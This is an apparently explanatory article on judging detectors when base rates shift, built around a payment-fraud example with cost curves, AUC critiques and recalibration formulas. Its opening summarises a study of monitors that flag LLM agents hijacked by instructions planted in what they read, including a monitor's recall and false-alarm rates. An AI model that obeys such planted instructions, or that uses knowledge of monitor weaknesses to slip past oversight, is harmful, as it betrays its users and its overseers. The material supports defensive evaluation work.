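A recent audit suggests that testers in at least one new field rarely take any of these steps. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) covers detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, and the detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. Abbasi and colleagues found eleven evaluations of such detectors, though their search wasn't systematic and may have missed some. In test sets with both classes, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or other anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Nobody knows the real share of hijacked sessions, but they expect it to be small.

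They then tested detectors of their own on 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. They set each threshold so that it would catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, and calculated precision for an attack rate of 2%:

| What the detector uses | Area under the ROC curve | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
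| General behaviour and tools called | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| General behaviour and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Full text of the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |

The second detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, which is what its area under the ROC curve measures. On the test set, about 80% of its alerts are real. At an attack rate of 2%, it raises 12 false alerts for every real one, and at 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. Its average precision also falls, from 0.52 at an attack rate of 10% to 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%.

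An earlier version of the study reached the lower attack rates by discarding attacks at random. For the second detector at 2%, this gave a confidence interval 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting, because a set with 825 harmless sessions and a 2% attack rate can include only 17 of the 831 attacks. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so the extra width is equivalent to discarding about five-sixths of the data.

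Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. Of the 825, 225 were hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. The second detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the rest. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 3.9% if all the harmless sessions were hard negatives and 11.7% if none were. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of negatives matters as much as the base rate. That is a little strong, since this detector's precision, calculated with the formula, rises from 4% to 31% over their range of attack rates, 1% to 10%. But the threefold difference due to the mix is still large, and a single false-positive rate doesn't show it. They recommend reporting the false-positive rate separately for each kind of negative. The payment company could do this for domestic and foreign payments, for example, and then vary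 their proportions as well as the base rate.

Results for AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, support the same conclusion. It prompts a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Using one commercial model, it caught 87% of attacks on one benchmark and 88% on another, but it flagged 31% of harmless sessions on the first and only 4% on the second. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is therefore 5% on the first and 32% on the second. The 32% is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 20% to 59%, because the second benchmark has only 392 harmless sessions and the monitor flagged about 15 of them.

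### How many negatives a test needs

The detector that reads the full text flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, so its measured precision is 100% at every attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues attribute its near-perfect results to the way the benchmark was generated. They calculate that its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would leave a precision of at least 77% at an attack rate of 2%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the same false-positive rate would reduce precision to roughly 15%, so the test set is too small to support a claim about attacks that rare.

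The number of negatives a test needs follows from the formula for precision. Suppose the goal is a precision of at least 50% at a base rate q of 0.1%, with a recall of 80%. Half the alerts are true when q · recall equals (1 − q) · FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate, so the FPR can be at most 0.001 × 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.08%. If it were exactly 0.08%, the probability of seeing no false alarms among n negatives would be 0.9992ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,750. A tester who runs the detector on 3,750 negatives without a false alarm can therefore state with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.08%. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable FPR gives approximately the number of negatives needed.

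| Base rate | Highest false-positive rate for 50% precision | Negatives needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 180 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 1,870 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 3,750 |
| 0.02% | 0.016% | 18,750 |

These are minimums, and a good detector can fail such a test by bad luck. One false alarm raises the requirement at a 0.1% base rate from 3,750 negatives to about 5,900. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.04%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,750 negatives. Giving that detector a four-in-five chance of passing would take about 24,000 negatives, with up to 12 false alarms allowed. The calculation also assumes that the negatives are independent. Thousands of payments by a few hundred customers contain less information than the same number by different people, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated some of their intervals by resampling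 whole groups of related sessions.

The number of positives in the test data matters more at the highest base rates in the grid. With 100 frauds in the test data and 80 of them caught, the true recall could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. This uncertainty has little effect on precision, but it makes the cost estimate much less certain in a surge, when nearly all of the company's costs come from missed fraud. At a base rate of 2%, the estimated cost is 105 per thousand payments, but the true cost could be from about 70 to 150. A test that covers both a lull and a surge therefore needs thousands of negatives to estimate the false alarm rate precisely and several hundred positives to do the same for the miss rate.

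## Which scores compare detectors over a whole range of base rates?

Suppose the payment company is offered a more sensitive detector. It would catch 95% of frauds instead of 80%, but it would also flag 3% of honest payments instead of 0.5%. Whether the company should switch depends on how common fraud is. At a base rate of q, the expected cost per payment is

q · M · (1 − recall) + (1 − q) · A · FPR,

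where M is the cost of a missed fraud (25 for this company) and A is the cost of a false alarm (1). Since recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) don't depend on q under label shift, a plot of the cost against q is a straight line. Per thousand payments, the current detector's line runs from 5 when there is no fraud to 5,000 when every payment is fraudulent. The sensitive detector's line starts higher, at 30, but rises only to 1,250.

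| Base rate | Cost per 1,000, current detector | Cost per 1,000, sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 6.0 | 30.2 |
| 0.2% | 15.0 | 32.4 |
| 0.5% | 30.0 | 36.1 |
| 1% | 55.0 | 42.2 |
| 2% | 104.9 | 54.4 |

The lines cross at a base rate of one in 151, or about 0.66%. Switching to the sensitive detector would more than double the company's costs on an ordinary day but nearly halve them in the surge. Which detector is better depends on the base rate, and testing them at only one base rate would not show this.

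### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte's *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* (2000) introduced the idea of comparing classifiers by such lines. Their longer account, *Cost Curves* (2005), compares a decision tree with a much simpler one-rule classifier, both trained on Japanese credit applications, where a positive is an approved application. With equal costs for both kinds of error, the two lines crossed at a base rate of 44.5%. That is also the share of positives in the dataset, so the classifiers would have tied on accuracy if compared on the data as it stood. The tree made fewer errors than the simple rule at lower base rates and more at higher ones. A similar German dataset has 70% positives, and Drummond and Holte point out that neither figure may reflect the real share of approvals.

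Two trivial policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything, also have cost lines. The current detector breaks even with flagging nothing at one fraud in 4,000 payments, or 0.025%, as before, and the sensitive detector does so at 0.13%. The cheapest policy is to flag nothing up to 0.025%, use the current detector up to 0.66%, use the sensitive one up to about 44%, and flag everything above that. The lowest parts of the lines across these ranges form their lower envelope.

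A detector that gives scores has a separate line for every threshold. The lower envelope of these lines is the detector's cost curve, which gives the cost at each base rate with the best threshold for that rate. The regret at each base rate is the vertical gap between the line for the company's fixed threshold and this curve.

On a plot like this, the base rates the company cares about all fall in the leftmost 2%. The standard cost curve, described in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), spreads this region out by combining the base rate and the costs on the horizontal axis. In the notation above, the horizontal position is q · M / (q · M + (1 − q) · A), which puts an ordinary day at 0.05, the crossing at 0.14 and the surge at 0.34. The vertical axis gives the cost as a share of what it would be if the detector got every case wrong.

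Flores and colleagues call the combined axis ambiguous. The crossing at 0.14 could mean either a base rate of 0.66% at today's costs or today's base rate with a missed fraud that costs 83 times as much as a false alarm. An axis that shows only the base rate, on a logarithmic scale, is easier to read for a team that knows its costs and is unsure only about the base rate.

### The ROC convex hull

Each detector is a line on the cost plot and a single point on the ROC plot of recall against the false-positive rate. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to read costs from the ROC plot. Two points have the same expected cost when the slope of the line between them is

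(1 − q) · A / (q · M).

This slope is how many points of recall a detector must gain to justify each extra percentage point of false alarms. On an ordinary day it is about 20. The sensitive detector adds 15 points of recall and 2.5 points of false alarms, a slope of only 6, so it is the worse choice. In the surge the required slope is about 2, so the sensitive detector is clearly the better choice. The required slope equals 6 at a base rate of 0.66%, where the cost lines cross.

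The ROC convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched over the top of all the detectors' points, with its ends at the points for flagging nothing and flagging everything. Provost and Fawcett show that a detector can be the cheapest for some combination of base rate and costs only if its point is on the hull. Between the company's two candidates, the hull is a straight line that passes through 89% recall at a 2% false-positive rate. A third detector with that false-positive rate and lower recall would never be the cheapest, however common or rare fraud became.

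The hull and the lower envelope contain the same information. If one detector's hull is above another's everywhere, its cost curve is below the other's everywhere, and no further comparison is necessary. If the hulls cross, Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping every classifier on the combined hull and choosing among them once the conditions are known. They give fraud detection as an example because the amount of fraud changes monthly, but the method depends on someone noticing the change.

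### What the area under the ROC curve averages

Many people want to rank detectors by a single number, which a plot doesn't provide. The usual choice is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Drummond and Holte object to every single-number measure because it can't show where one classifier beats another. They quote Adams and Hand's argument that if the real conditions are known to lie on one side of the point where two classifiers' curves cross, an average over both sides is worthless.

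AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fraudulent payment a higher score than a random legitimate one. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but Flores and colleagues show that, for a calibrated detector, it is also an average of accuracy over many base rates.

1. Adjust every score to a base rate of 50%, and call the result t. Let m(t) be the density of these scores in a population with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments. Since the scores are calibrated, a share t of the payments at score t are fraudulent. The density of t is therefore 2t · m(t) among frauds and 2(1 − t) · m(t) among honest payments.
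2. Draw an honest payment at random. If its score is t, the chance that a random fraud scores higher is the recall at threshold t. AUC is therefore ∫ 2(1 − t) · m(t) · recall(t) dt. Drawing the fraud first gives the same AUC as ∫ 2t · m(t) · (1 − FPR(t)) dt.
3. Take the average of the two expressions:

AUC = ∫ m(t) · [(1 − t) · recall(t) + t · (1 − FPR(t))] dt.

The part in square brackets is the detector's accuracy at a base rate of 1 − t. The threshold t gives the best accuracy at that base rate because a payment with score t has a likelihood ratio of t/(1 − t), which multiplied by the prior odds of (1 − t)/t gives even odds. So AUC is the average of the detector's best accuracy at a base rate of 1 − t, with t drawn from its own scores on balanced data.

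The version of the paper dated 30 June 2025 has an extra factor of ½ in front of this average. The ½ must be an error, because a perfect detector has an accuracy of 1 at every base rate and an AUC of 1. The proof loses factors of 4 and 2 when it reweights the data. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives a related formula for AUC in terms of expected cost. On balanced data, it agrees with the average above, without the ½.

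The trouble with this average is where the weights come from. Suppose each of the company's candidates gives only two scores, one for flagged payments and one for the rest:

| | Current detector | Sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Lower base rate in the average | 0.6% (weight 40%) | 3.1% (weight 49%) |
| Higher base rate in the average | 83% (weight 60%) | 95% (weight 51%) |

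The sensitive detector has the higher AUC, though it would cost the company more than twice as much on an ordinary day. For each detector, more than half the weight falls on a base rate at which most payments would be fraudulent. The base rates also differ between the two columns, so the two AUCs average over different conditions. And accuracy counts a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad. Counting a missed fraud as 25 false alarms would move the current detector's two base rates to 0.025% and 17%, where its cost line meets those of the two trivial policies, but the weights would still come from the detector.

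David Hand made the same objection in 2009 in terms of how bad each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues explain in the *Consequentialist Critique* that, under AUC, how bad it is to miss a cancer depends on the model trained to predict outcomes. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks cases.

AUC is easier to justify when the number of cases people can act on is fixed in advance, like beds in an intensive care unit, but unknown to whoever chooses the model. The *Consequentialist Critique* recommends it for this situation. However, AUC gives equal weight to every possible number, from one case to all of them, and a company that can review 5,000 payments out of a million cares about only a tiny part of that range.

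### A log score with bounds

Flores and colleagues propose scoring a detector by its average net benefit over a range of base rates. The user chooses the range's lower bound a and upper bound b, and a cost ratio. Their version of net benefit gives one point for each caught fraud and a smaller amount, here 1/25 of a point, for each honest payment that the detector lets through. At any base rate, the detector with the higher net benefit also has the lower expected cost.

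The average is uniform in the log odds of the base rate. A disease can be a hundred times as common in one population as in another, and an average uniform in the base rate itself would give almost all the weight to the top of such a range. For the company, natural bounds are the base rates in the lull (0.02%) and the surge (2%). The ordinary base rate of 0.2% is almost exactly halfway between them in log odds.

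Each payment has a break-even base rate, at which its adjusted probability of fraud is exactly 1/26, the company's threshold for flagging. A detector with adjusted scores flags the payment at every base rate above that point and at none below it, so the score can be calculated without a separate test at every base rate.

| Score at a 0.2% base rate | Break-even base rate | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
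| 0.001 | 7.4% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 0.79% |
| 0.10 | 0.072% | 0.072% |
| 0.90 | 0.0009% | 0.02% |

Clipping means moving any break-even rate outside the bounds to the nearest bound. The payment with a score of 0.90 would be worth flagging anywhere between 0.02% and 2%, so it makes no difference how far below 0.02% its break-even rate is. With k for a payment's clipped break-even rate, the average net benefit is

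(1/L) · [mean of ln((1 − k)/(1 − b)) over frauds + (1/25) · mean of ln(k/a) over honest payments],

where L is the log odds of b minus the log odds of a. For other costs, replace 1/25 with the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed positive. The formula takes the means within each class, so the test data can have any base rate. Flores and colleagues write it as a single average over reweighted data, but their printed constant is twice too large. With equal costs, it would give a perfect detector a score of 2, when its net benefit is 1 at every base rate.

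Without the bounds, this becomes the ordinary log score, or cross-entropy, which averages over every base rate from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Flores and colleagues agree with earlier critics that such a wide range isn't useful in a clinic. With the company's bounds, only scores between about 0.004 and 0.29 need to be accurate, because clipping removes any differences outside that band.

The *Consequentialist Critique* gives an example in which bounding the range changed which model scored best, though the range was of decision thresholds and the base rate stayed fixed. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they recommend the drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One of the four models compared had been tuned for a threshold of 2%. It had the worst log loss over all thresholds, 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others, but the best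 between 1.66% and 3%, 0.0123 against 0.0153.

The bounded score describes a detector whose owner adjusts the scores to each new base rate. If nobody is going to adjust anything, it is more honest to average the straight cost lines. Doing this for the company's two candidates shows how much the choices matter:

| Range and weighting | Average cost per 1,000, current detector | Average cost per 1,000, sensitive detector |
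|---|---|---|
| 0.02% to 2%, uniform in log odds | 26.6 | 35.3 |
| 0.02% to 2%, uniform in the base rate | 55.4 | 42.3 |
| 0.2% to 2%, uniform in log odds | 44.2 | 39.6 |

The current detector does better in the first row and worse in the other two. When the lines cross inside the range, the detector with the better average depends on how much weight the base rates on each side of the crossing get, so a report should give the crossing point along with the average. Flores and colleagues suggest taking the bounds from experts, surveys or earlier estimates. That is easier than specifying a full probability distribution, but whoever chooses the bounds still has to justify them.

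### Deaths in intensive care

Flores and colleagues illustrate their method with the freely available part of eICU, a database of intensive-care patients. They looked at predictions of in-hospital death made by APACHE IV, a widely used severity score. Both AUC and accuracy were higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, which would suggest that the predictions worked better for African American patients.

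Flores and colleagues averaged over a range of base rates bounded by the two groups' own death rates, comparing the groups at equal rates within that range. The predictions were consistently less accurate for African American patients. The apparent advantage in accuracy for these patients came entirely from the difference in death rates.

They then recalibrated the predictions for each group to separate two sources of error. The AUC was higher for African American patients because the predictions better distinguished those who died from those who survived. But the probabilities were badly miscalibrated for that group and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients, and the loss from miscalibration outweighed the gain from better ranking. AUC doesn't measure calibration, and adding a separate calibration measure wouldn't show which effect was larger, because the two measures have different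 units. The average score measures both effects in the same units.

The example is very weak evidence about APACHE IV, though. About 10% of patients died and about 10% were African American, so only around 1% were African American patients who died. The gap between the groups is well within the 95% confidence interval, and Flores and colleagues say that we can't really conclude anything from the public data. In the full database, they found that the predictions had similar quality for the two groups, and that most of the difference in clinical usefulness came from the difference in death rates. The example does show how the calculation works and that the measures can disagree.

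Flores and colleagues list several limits of the method. It assumes that the base rate is known when the detector is in use, so an error in estimating it would add to the error of the decisions. It uses a single cost ratio, and also allowing for uncertainty about costs leads to formulas that are slow to calculate and hard to interpret. Unequal costs make the score noisier, which matters for the company because each missed fraud in its test data counts 25 times as much as a false alarm. Finally, the same cost ratio can be expressed in several ways, which give different averages because "uniform" means something different in each.

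### When average precision and F1 mislead

Average precision, or the closely related area under the precision-recall curve, is a reasonable way to compare how well two detectors rank the same month's payments. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses average precision to choose between models for this reason. It also warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different base rates. The exception is a perfect ranking, which scores 1 at any base rate.

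Comparisons between months therefore need the fixed reference rate described earlier, or a rise in fraud can hide a decline in the detector's performance. In some applications, the share of positives can vary tenfold from one day to the next, according to Siblini and colleagues. Sometimes the dependence on the base rate is useful, for example when a manager wants to know how many of next month's alerts will be real. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) examines the common claim that this dependence is an advantage and finds it too vague to evaluate, because whether the dependence helps varies with the context.

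F1 has the same problem. Following *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which isolates the effect of the base rate, it can be written as

F1 = 2 · recall / (1 + recall + FPR · (1 − q)/q).

As positives become rarer, the last term grows and F1 falls at every threshold, so the best F1 falls too. Fixing q at a reference rate, as *Steering LLMs?* does, removes the effect.

A reference rate doesn't make F1 take account of costs, though. *Evaluation of performance measures*, a review of 32 measures for medical prediction models, checked whether each one rewards correct probabilities, and whether it either measures purely statistical performance or takes proper account of costs. Only F1 failed on both counts. In the payment company's surge, the current detector has an F1 of 0.78 and the sensitive one 0.56, though the sensitive one costs about half as much. F1 favours the current detector at every base rate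 up to about 11%, but the cost lines cross at 0.66%, so a company that chose by F1 would pick the more expensive detector at every base rate in between.

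## How is a detector corrected when the new base rate is known?

If the new base rate is known and the change is a label shift, a single multiplication corrects every score. A company may know the rate, for example, because it set the rate itself by discarding training data, or because it is entering a market with published fraud figures. Otherwise, it has to estimate the rate first, which is a separate problem.

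Label shift multiplies every payment's odds of fraud by the odds factor r, by the odds form of Bayes' rule given earlier. The corrected probability for a score s is r · s / (1 − s + r · s). In log odds (logits), the correction adds ln r to every score, which is 2.32 in the payment company's surge and −2.30 in the lull. A payment with a score of 0.02 therefore has a 17% chance of being fraudulent in the surge and 0.2% in the lull.

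*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives the correction for any number of classes. Each class's probability is multiplied by the ratio of its new share of cases to its old share, and each result is then divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the result for two classes and notes that it concerns true probabilities, regardless of how the classifier estimates them. Bayes' rule also works with the score in place of the features x, so the old scores must be calibrated but don't have to be the best possible predictions.

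### Moving the threshold instead

The correction never changes the order of the payments, so a company that only needs flags can keep the original scores and move the threshold. The company should flag a payment when its true odds of fraud are above 1 to 25. The true odds are r times the odds given by the score, so the threshold on the original odds is 1/(25r).

| | Lull (0.02%) | Ordinary day (0.2%) | Surge (2%) |
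|---|---|---|---|
| Odds factor r | 0.10 | 1 | 10.2 |
| Threshold on the corrected score | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Equivalent threshold on the original score | 0.29 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Both methods flag exactly the same payments. If the company uses both by mistake, perhaps because one team corrects the scores and another moves the threshold, it applies r twice. In the surge, it would then flag payments with only a 0.4% chance of being fraudulent.

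Correcting the scores is more convenient when the threshold differs from payment to payment. Elkan gives an example in which a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns it 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. When the base rate changes, the bank can correct each score once and keep the same rule for setting the threshold from the payment amount.

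The new thresholds also depend on parts of the score range that didn't matter before. On an ordinary day, the company treats payments scoring 0.002 and 0.006 the same way, but in the surge these scores are on opposite sides of the threshold. A system that rounds its scores to two decimal places couldn't apply the new threshold.

If the scores rank payments well but are poorly calibrated, the company can choose the threshold by trial. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be too extreme even when their ranking is right. For a new base rate, the company would reweight its old labelled payments as described earlier and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost. This method assumes label shift but doesn't need calibrated scores.

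### Undersampled training data

When builders discard negatives to balance their training data, they know the resulting shift exactly. Suppose they keep every fraud and a random share β of the honest payments. The odds of fraud in the training data are then 1/β times the real odds, so the correction multiplies them by β. In terms of probabilities, a score p_s from the undersampled model becomes

p = β · p_s / (β · p_s − p_s + 1).

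*Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula for undersampling. The formula is the general correction with r = β.

To balance one day's data, the payment company would keep 2,000 of its 998,000 honest payments, so β is 1/499. A score of 0.5 from the resulting model means a 0.2% chance of fraud, and the cost-based threshold of 1/26 corresponds to a score of 0.95 from this model. If the company applied the 1/26 threshold to the uncorrected score, it would flag payments with as little as a one in 12,500 chance of fraud. Corrections for several shifts multiply, so correcting the balanced model's output for the surge takes a single factor of 1/499 × 10.2, or 1/49, which is the odds of fraud in the surge.

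Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, tested how well the formula works when the model is imperfect. They simulated models with various errors on cases whose true probabilities were known. In one setting, these probabilities averaged 0.22%, close to the company's fraud rate. The formula was exact for a model that had learned the undersampled data perfectly, and it did nearly as well as the best alternative when the model's errors were small and random. But when the model pushed its scores towards 0 and 1, the corrected probabilities were off by 0.30 percentage points on average, more than the average probability itself.

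The formula did badly because it preserves any error in the model's odds. Where the right score on the balanced data was 0.90, this model gave 0.98, which overstates the odds sixfold, and multiplying by β leaves them six times too high. A second model fitted to a million labelled cases with the natural base rate reduced the average error to 0.0001. A company usually has such data, since it discarded the honest payments only for training, and should use it to check the formula.

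Phelps and colleagues also warn about Platt scaling, a popular method that fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the scores. In its usual form, it can't correct even a perfect model trained on undersampled data, because it assumes that the true log odds are linear in the score. They are actually linear in the score's log odds, so using the score's log odds as the input fixes the problem.

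SMOTE, a common alternative to undersampling, adds artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. The artificial frauds don't have the same distribution of features as real frauds, so this isn't label shift, and no value of r can undo it. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that the formula for undersampling doesn't correct for SMOTE, but that recalibrating on held-out data reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.061 to 0.021 over five datasets.

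Liu also reports that undersampling raised this gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 1.4% positives, and attributes most of the increase to the tiny training sets that remained, because a control model did just as badly after training on a balanced sample of the same size. But that sample had the same wrong base rate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the base rate. A model that has learned a base rate of 50% would be far off at 1.4% however much data it was trained on.

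### Temperature scaling lacks a bias term

Temperature scaling is a standard way to recalibrate neural networks. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T. A temperature above 1 moves all the scores towards 0.5, which helps when a network is overconfident, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. A rise in the base rate requires something else, because every score has to move in the same direction. In the surge, three scores would need three different temperatures:

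| Original score | Correct probability in the surge | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T. A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, so this division cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, and no temperature can raise a score of 0.10 to 0.53. Adding a constant bias term of ln r to every logit corrects all three scores. Affine scaling does both by replacing each logit z with a · z + b, where the slope a corrects overconfidence or underconfidence and the bias b corrects for the new base rate.

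A company with labelled cases from the new population can also fit the bias b to those cases. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) does this for a clinical model, choosing b so that the average corrected score in a small labelled pilot equals the pilot's share of positives. If label shift holds and the original scores are calibrated, b is roughly ln r, apart from sampling error.

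The average is a useful check even when the company has calculated b from r. Over a day of the surge, the corrected scores of the million payments should add up to about 20,000. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives an example that fails this check. The base rate rises from 1% to 5%, but the average probability after the label-shift correction isn't 5%. Seven other recalibration methods give an average of exactly or nearly 5%. A mismatch means that the scores were miscalibrated, the assumed rate is wrong, or the features have changed in some way other than label shift. Adjusting b until the average is right hides the mismatch without making the individual probabilities correct.

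### How well the correction works in tests

The main controlled test comes from Godau and colleagues' study of 30 medical image tasks, which also measured the damage from uncorrected shifts described earlier. They fitted affine scaling to labelled development data, weighting each class to match its share in the new population, so they needed the new shares but no new labels. Temperature scaling didn't keep the networks calibrated as the imbalance grew, but weighted affine scaling kept the calibration error low up to ten to one, the largest imbalance they tested.

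This recalibration produced the 25% fall in errors mentioned earlier. With it, the ordinary rule of choosing the most probable class worked at every imbalance. The company can do the same by keeping its threshold at 1/26 and correcting the scores.

Recalibration did much less to keep F1 stable across base rates, because F1 depends on the base rate even for a perfectly corrected detector. The largest F1 gap between the balanced data and a shifted sample fell only from 0.46 to 0.35.

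Godau and colleagues created the shifts by subsampling, which guarantees label shift, and they knew the new class shares. Their result is strong evidence that the correction works on real neural networks when its assumptions hold, but it can't show how often they hold in hospitals. The shifts were also moderate by the standards of fraud detection. At an imbalance of ten, the rarer of two classes still makes up 9% of cases. Godau's group published a follow-up in 2025, which *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* describes as a new workflow for handling prevalence shifts. The work identifies three stages that need attention: recalibration, the decision rule and performance assessment.

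Older results are similar. Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on 50 cases of each class from three medical datasets and tested them on data with 20% positives. Correcting the outputs with the true base rate raised accuracy from 67% to 78% for diabetes and from 68% to 79% for liver disorders. For breast cancer, accuracy rose only from 91.3% to 92.6%, probably because its classes are easier to separate, so fewer cases are close enough to the boundary for the correction to change their classification.

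Retraining a classifier for the new rate did worse than correcting its outputs in the one direct comparison among these studies. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, either corrected the outputs of image classifiers with 100 to 1,000 classes or trained new classifiers on images drawn in the new proportions.

| Training and test data | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, corrected outputs | Accuracy, retrained |
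|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, uneven to even | 31.7% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-100, even to uneven | 63.8% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Places365, uneven to even | 25.1% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, uneven to even | 34.3% | 37.3% | 30.0% |

They retrained only once per dataset, but most of the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs of the corrected classifiers. When the training data were uneven, retraining was usually worse than doing nothing. Some classes had only four or five training images, and a network that sees the same few images repeatedly may well memorise them.

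Sipka and colleagues also tested the correction on a shift they hadn't created themselves. They trained a classifier on web images spread unevenly across classes and tested it on ImageNet's standard validation set, which has the same number of images in each class. The correction raised accuracy from 57.1% to 58.2%, a smaller gain than in the artificial shifts. The web images differ from ImageNet's in more than class proportions.

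They had first recalibrated this classifier with a version of temperature scaling that adds a bias for each class. They caution that the method is unreliable for networks trained on uneven data. In their results, though, it caused no harm when the new class shares were known and they took the old ones from the network's average predictions. The large losses came when they estimated the new shares or took the old ones from label counts.

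### Keeping the base rate out of the score

All these corrections divide out an old base rate and multiply in a new one. Developers of speaker-recognition systems avoid the first step by leaving the base rate out of the output. Such a system compares two recordings and gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recordings are if the same person is speaking in both than if two different people are. The developer can't know the base rate because it depends on the use. Most people who phone a bank and give a customer's name are that customer, but a search through thousands of recordings for one voice will find few matches. Whoever uses the system supplies the base rate and decides how much each kind of error matters.

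The payment company could do the same by multiplying each score's odds by 499, which removes the ordinary day's fraud odds of 1 to 499. The score of 0.10 becomes the likelihood ratio of 55 calculated earlier and keeps that value whatever happens to the fraud rate. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) gives the matching decision rule, which flags a payment when its likelihood ratio is above the odds against fraud multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The company's threshold is then 499 × 1/25, or about 20, on an ordinary day. It falls to 2 in the surge and rises to 200 in the lull, so the payment with a ratio of 55 goes unflagged only in the lull.

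Storing the ratio makes it harder to apply a correction twice or to forget which base rate a score assumes. It also lets different users of one detector supply their own base rates, but they have to be careful with evidence the detector has already used. If the merchant's country is one of the detector's features, the ratio already reflects the higher risk of foreign payments, and giving those payments a higher base rate would count that risk twice.

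An estimated likelihood ratio, unlike the true one, can depend on the mix of cases in training. Alsulaimawi proves that the estimates are the same for any training mix if the network has enough capacity. The comparison by Sipka and colleagues suggests that practice can be far from that ideal. Their retrained networks should match the corrected ones if data are unlimited, but on ImageNet they were seven percentage points less accurate. A company that retrains its detector on a new mix should therefore check the calibration of the new ratios before keeping its old thresholds.

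### When the assumed rate is wrong

The corrected odds are the old odds times r, so if the assumed r is k times the true one, every payment's corrected odds are wrong by the same factor k. The errors in the probabilities are uneven. In the surge, an r that is half or double the true value has these effects:

| Original score | Corrected with half the true r | Corrected with the true r | Corrected with double the true r |
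|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Errors in the fraud probability affect the decision to flag only near the threshold. Suppose the company assumes a fraud rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%, so k is about a half. It will flag payments with a fraud probability above 7.5% when it should flag those above 3.8%. Failing to flag a payment between those two thresholds adds an expected cost of at most 0.9 false alarms. Without any correction, k is about a tenth and the extra cost is up to 6.5 false alarms per payment. If the scores are calibrated and label shift holds, any correction in the right direction reduces the expected cost as long as it doesn't overshoot.

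Overestimating the rate causes unnecessary alerts. Each costs far less than a missed fraud, but an overestimate can produce a great many of them because low scores are much more common than high ones.

An error in the old base rate does the same damage as an error in the new one, since r is the ratio of the two odds. A network's scores don't always reflect the class shares in its training labels, so counting those labels can give the wrong old base rate for the correction. On Places365, Sipka and colleagues got an average accuracy of 28% when they took the old class shares from the label counts, with large differences between runs. When they used the network's average predictions on the training data, accuracy was 33% and varied little. Before relying on its value of r, the payment company can check whether its scores on the original data average 0.2%.

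## How can the new base rate be estimated before labels arrive?

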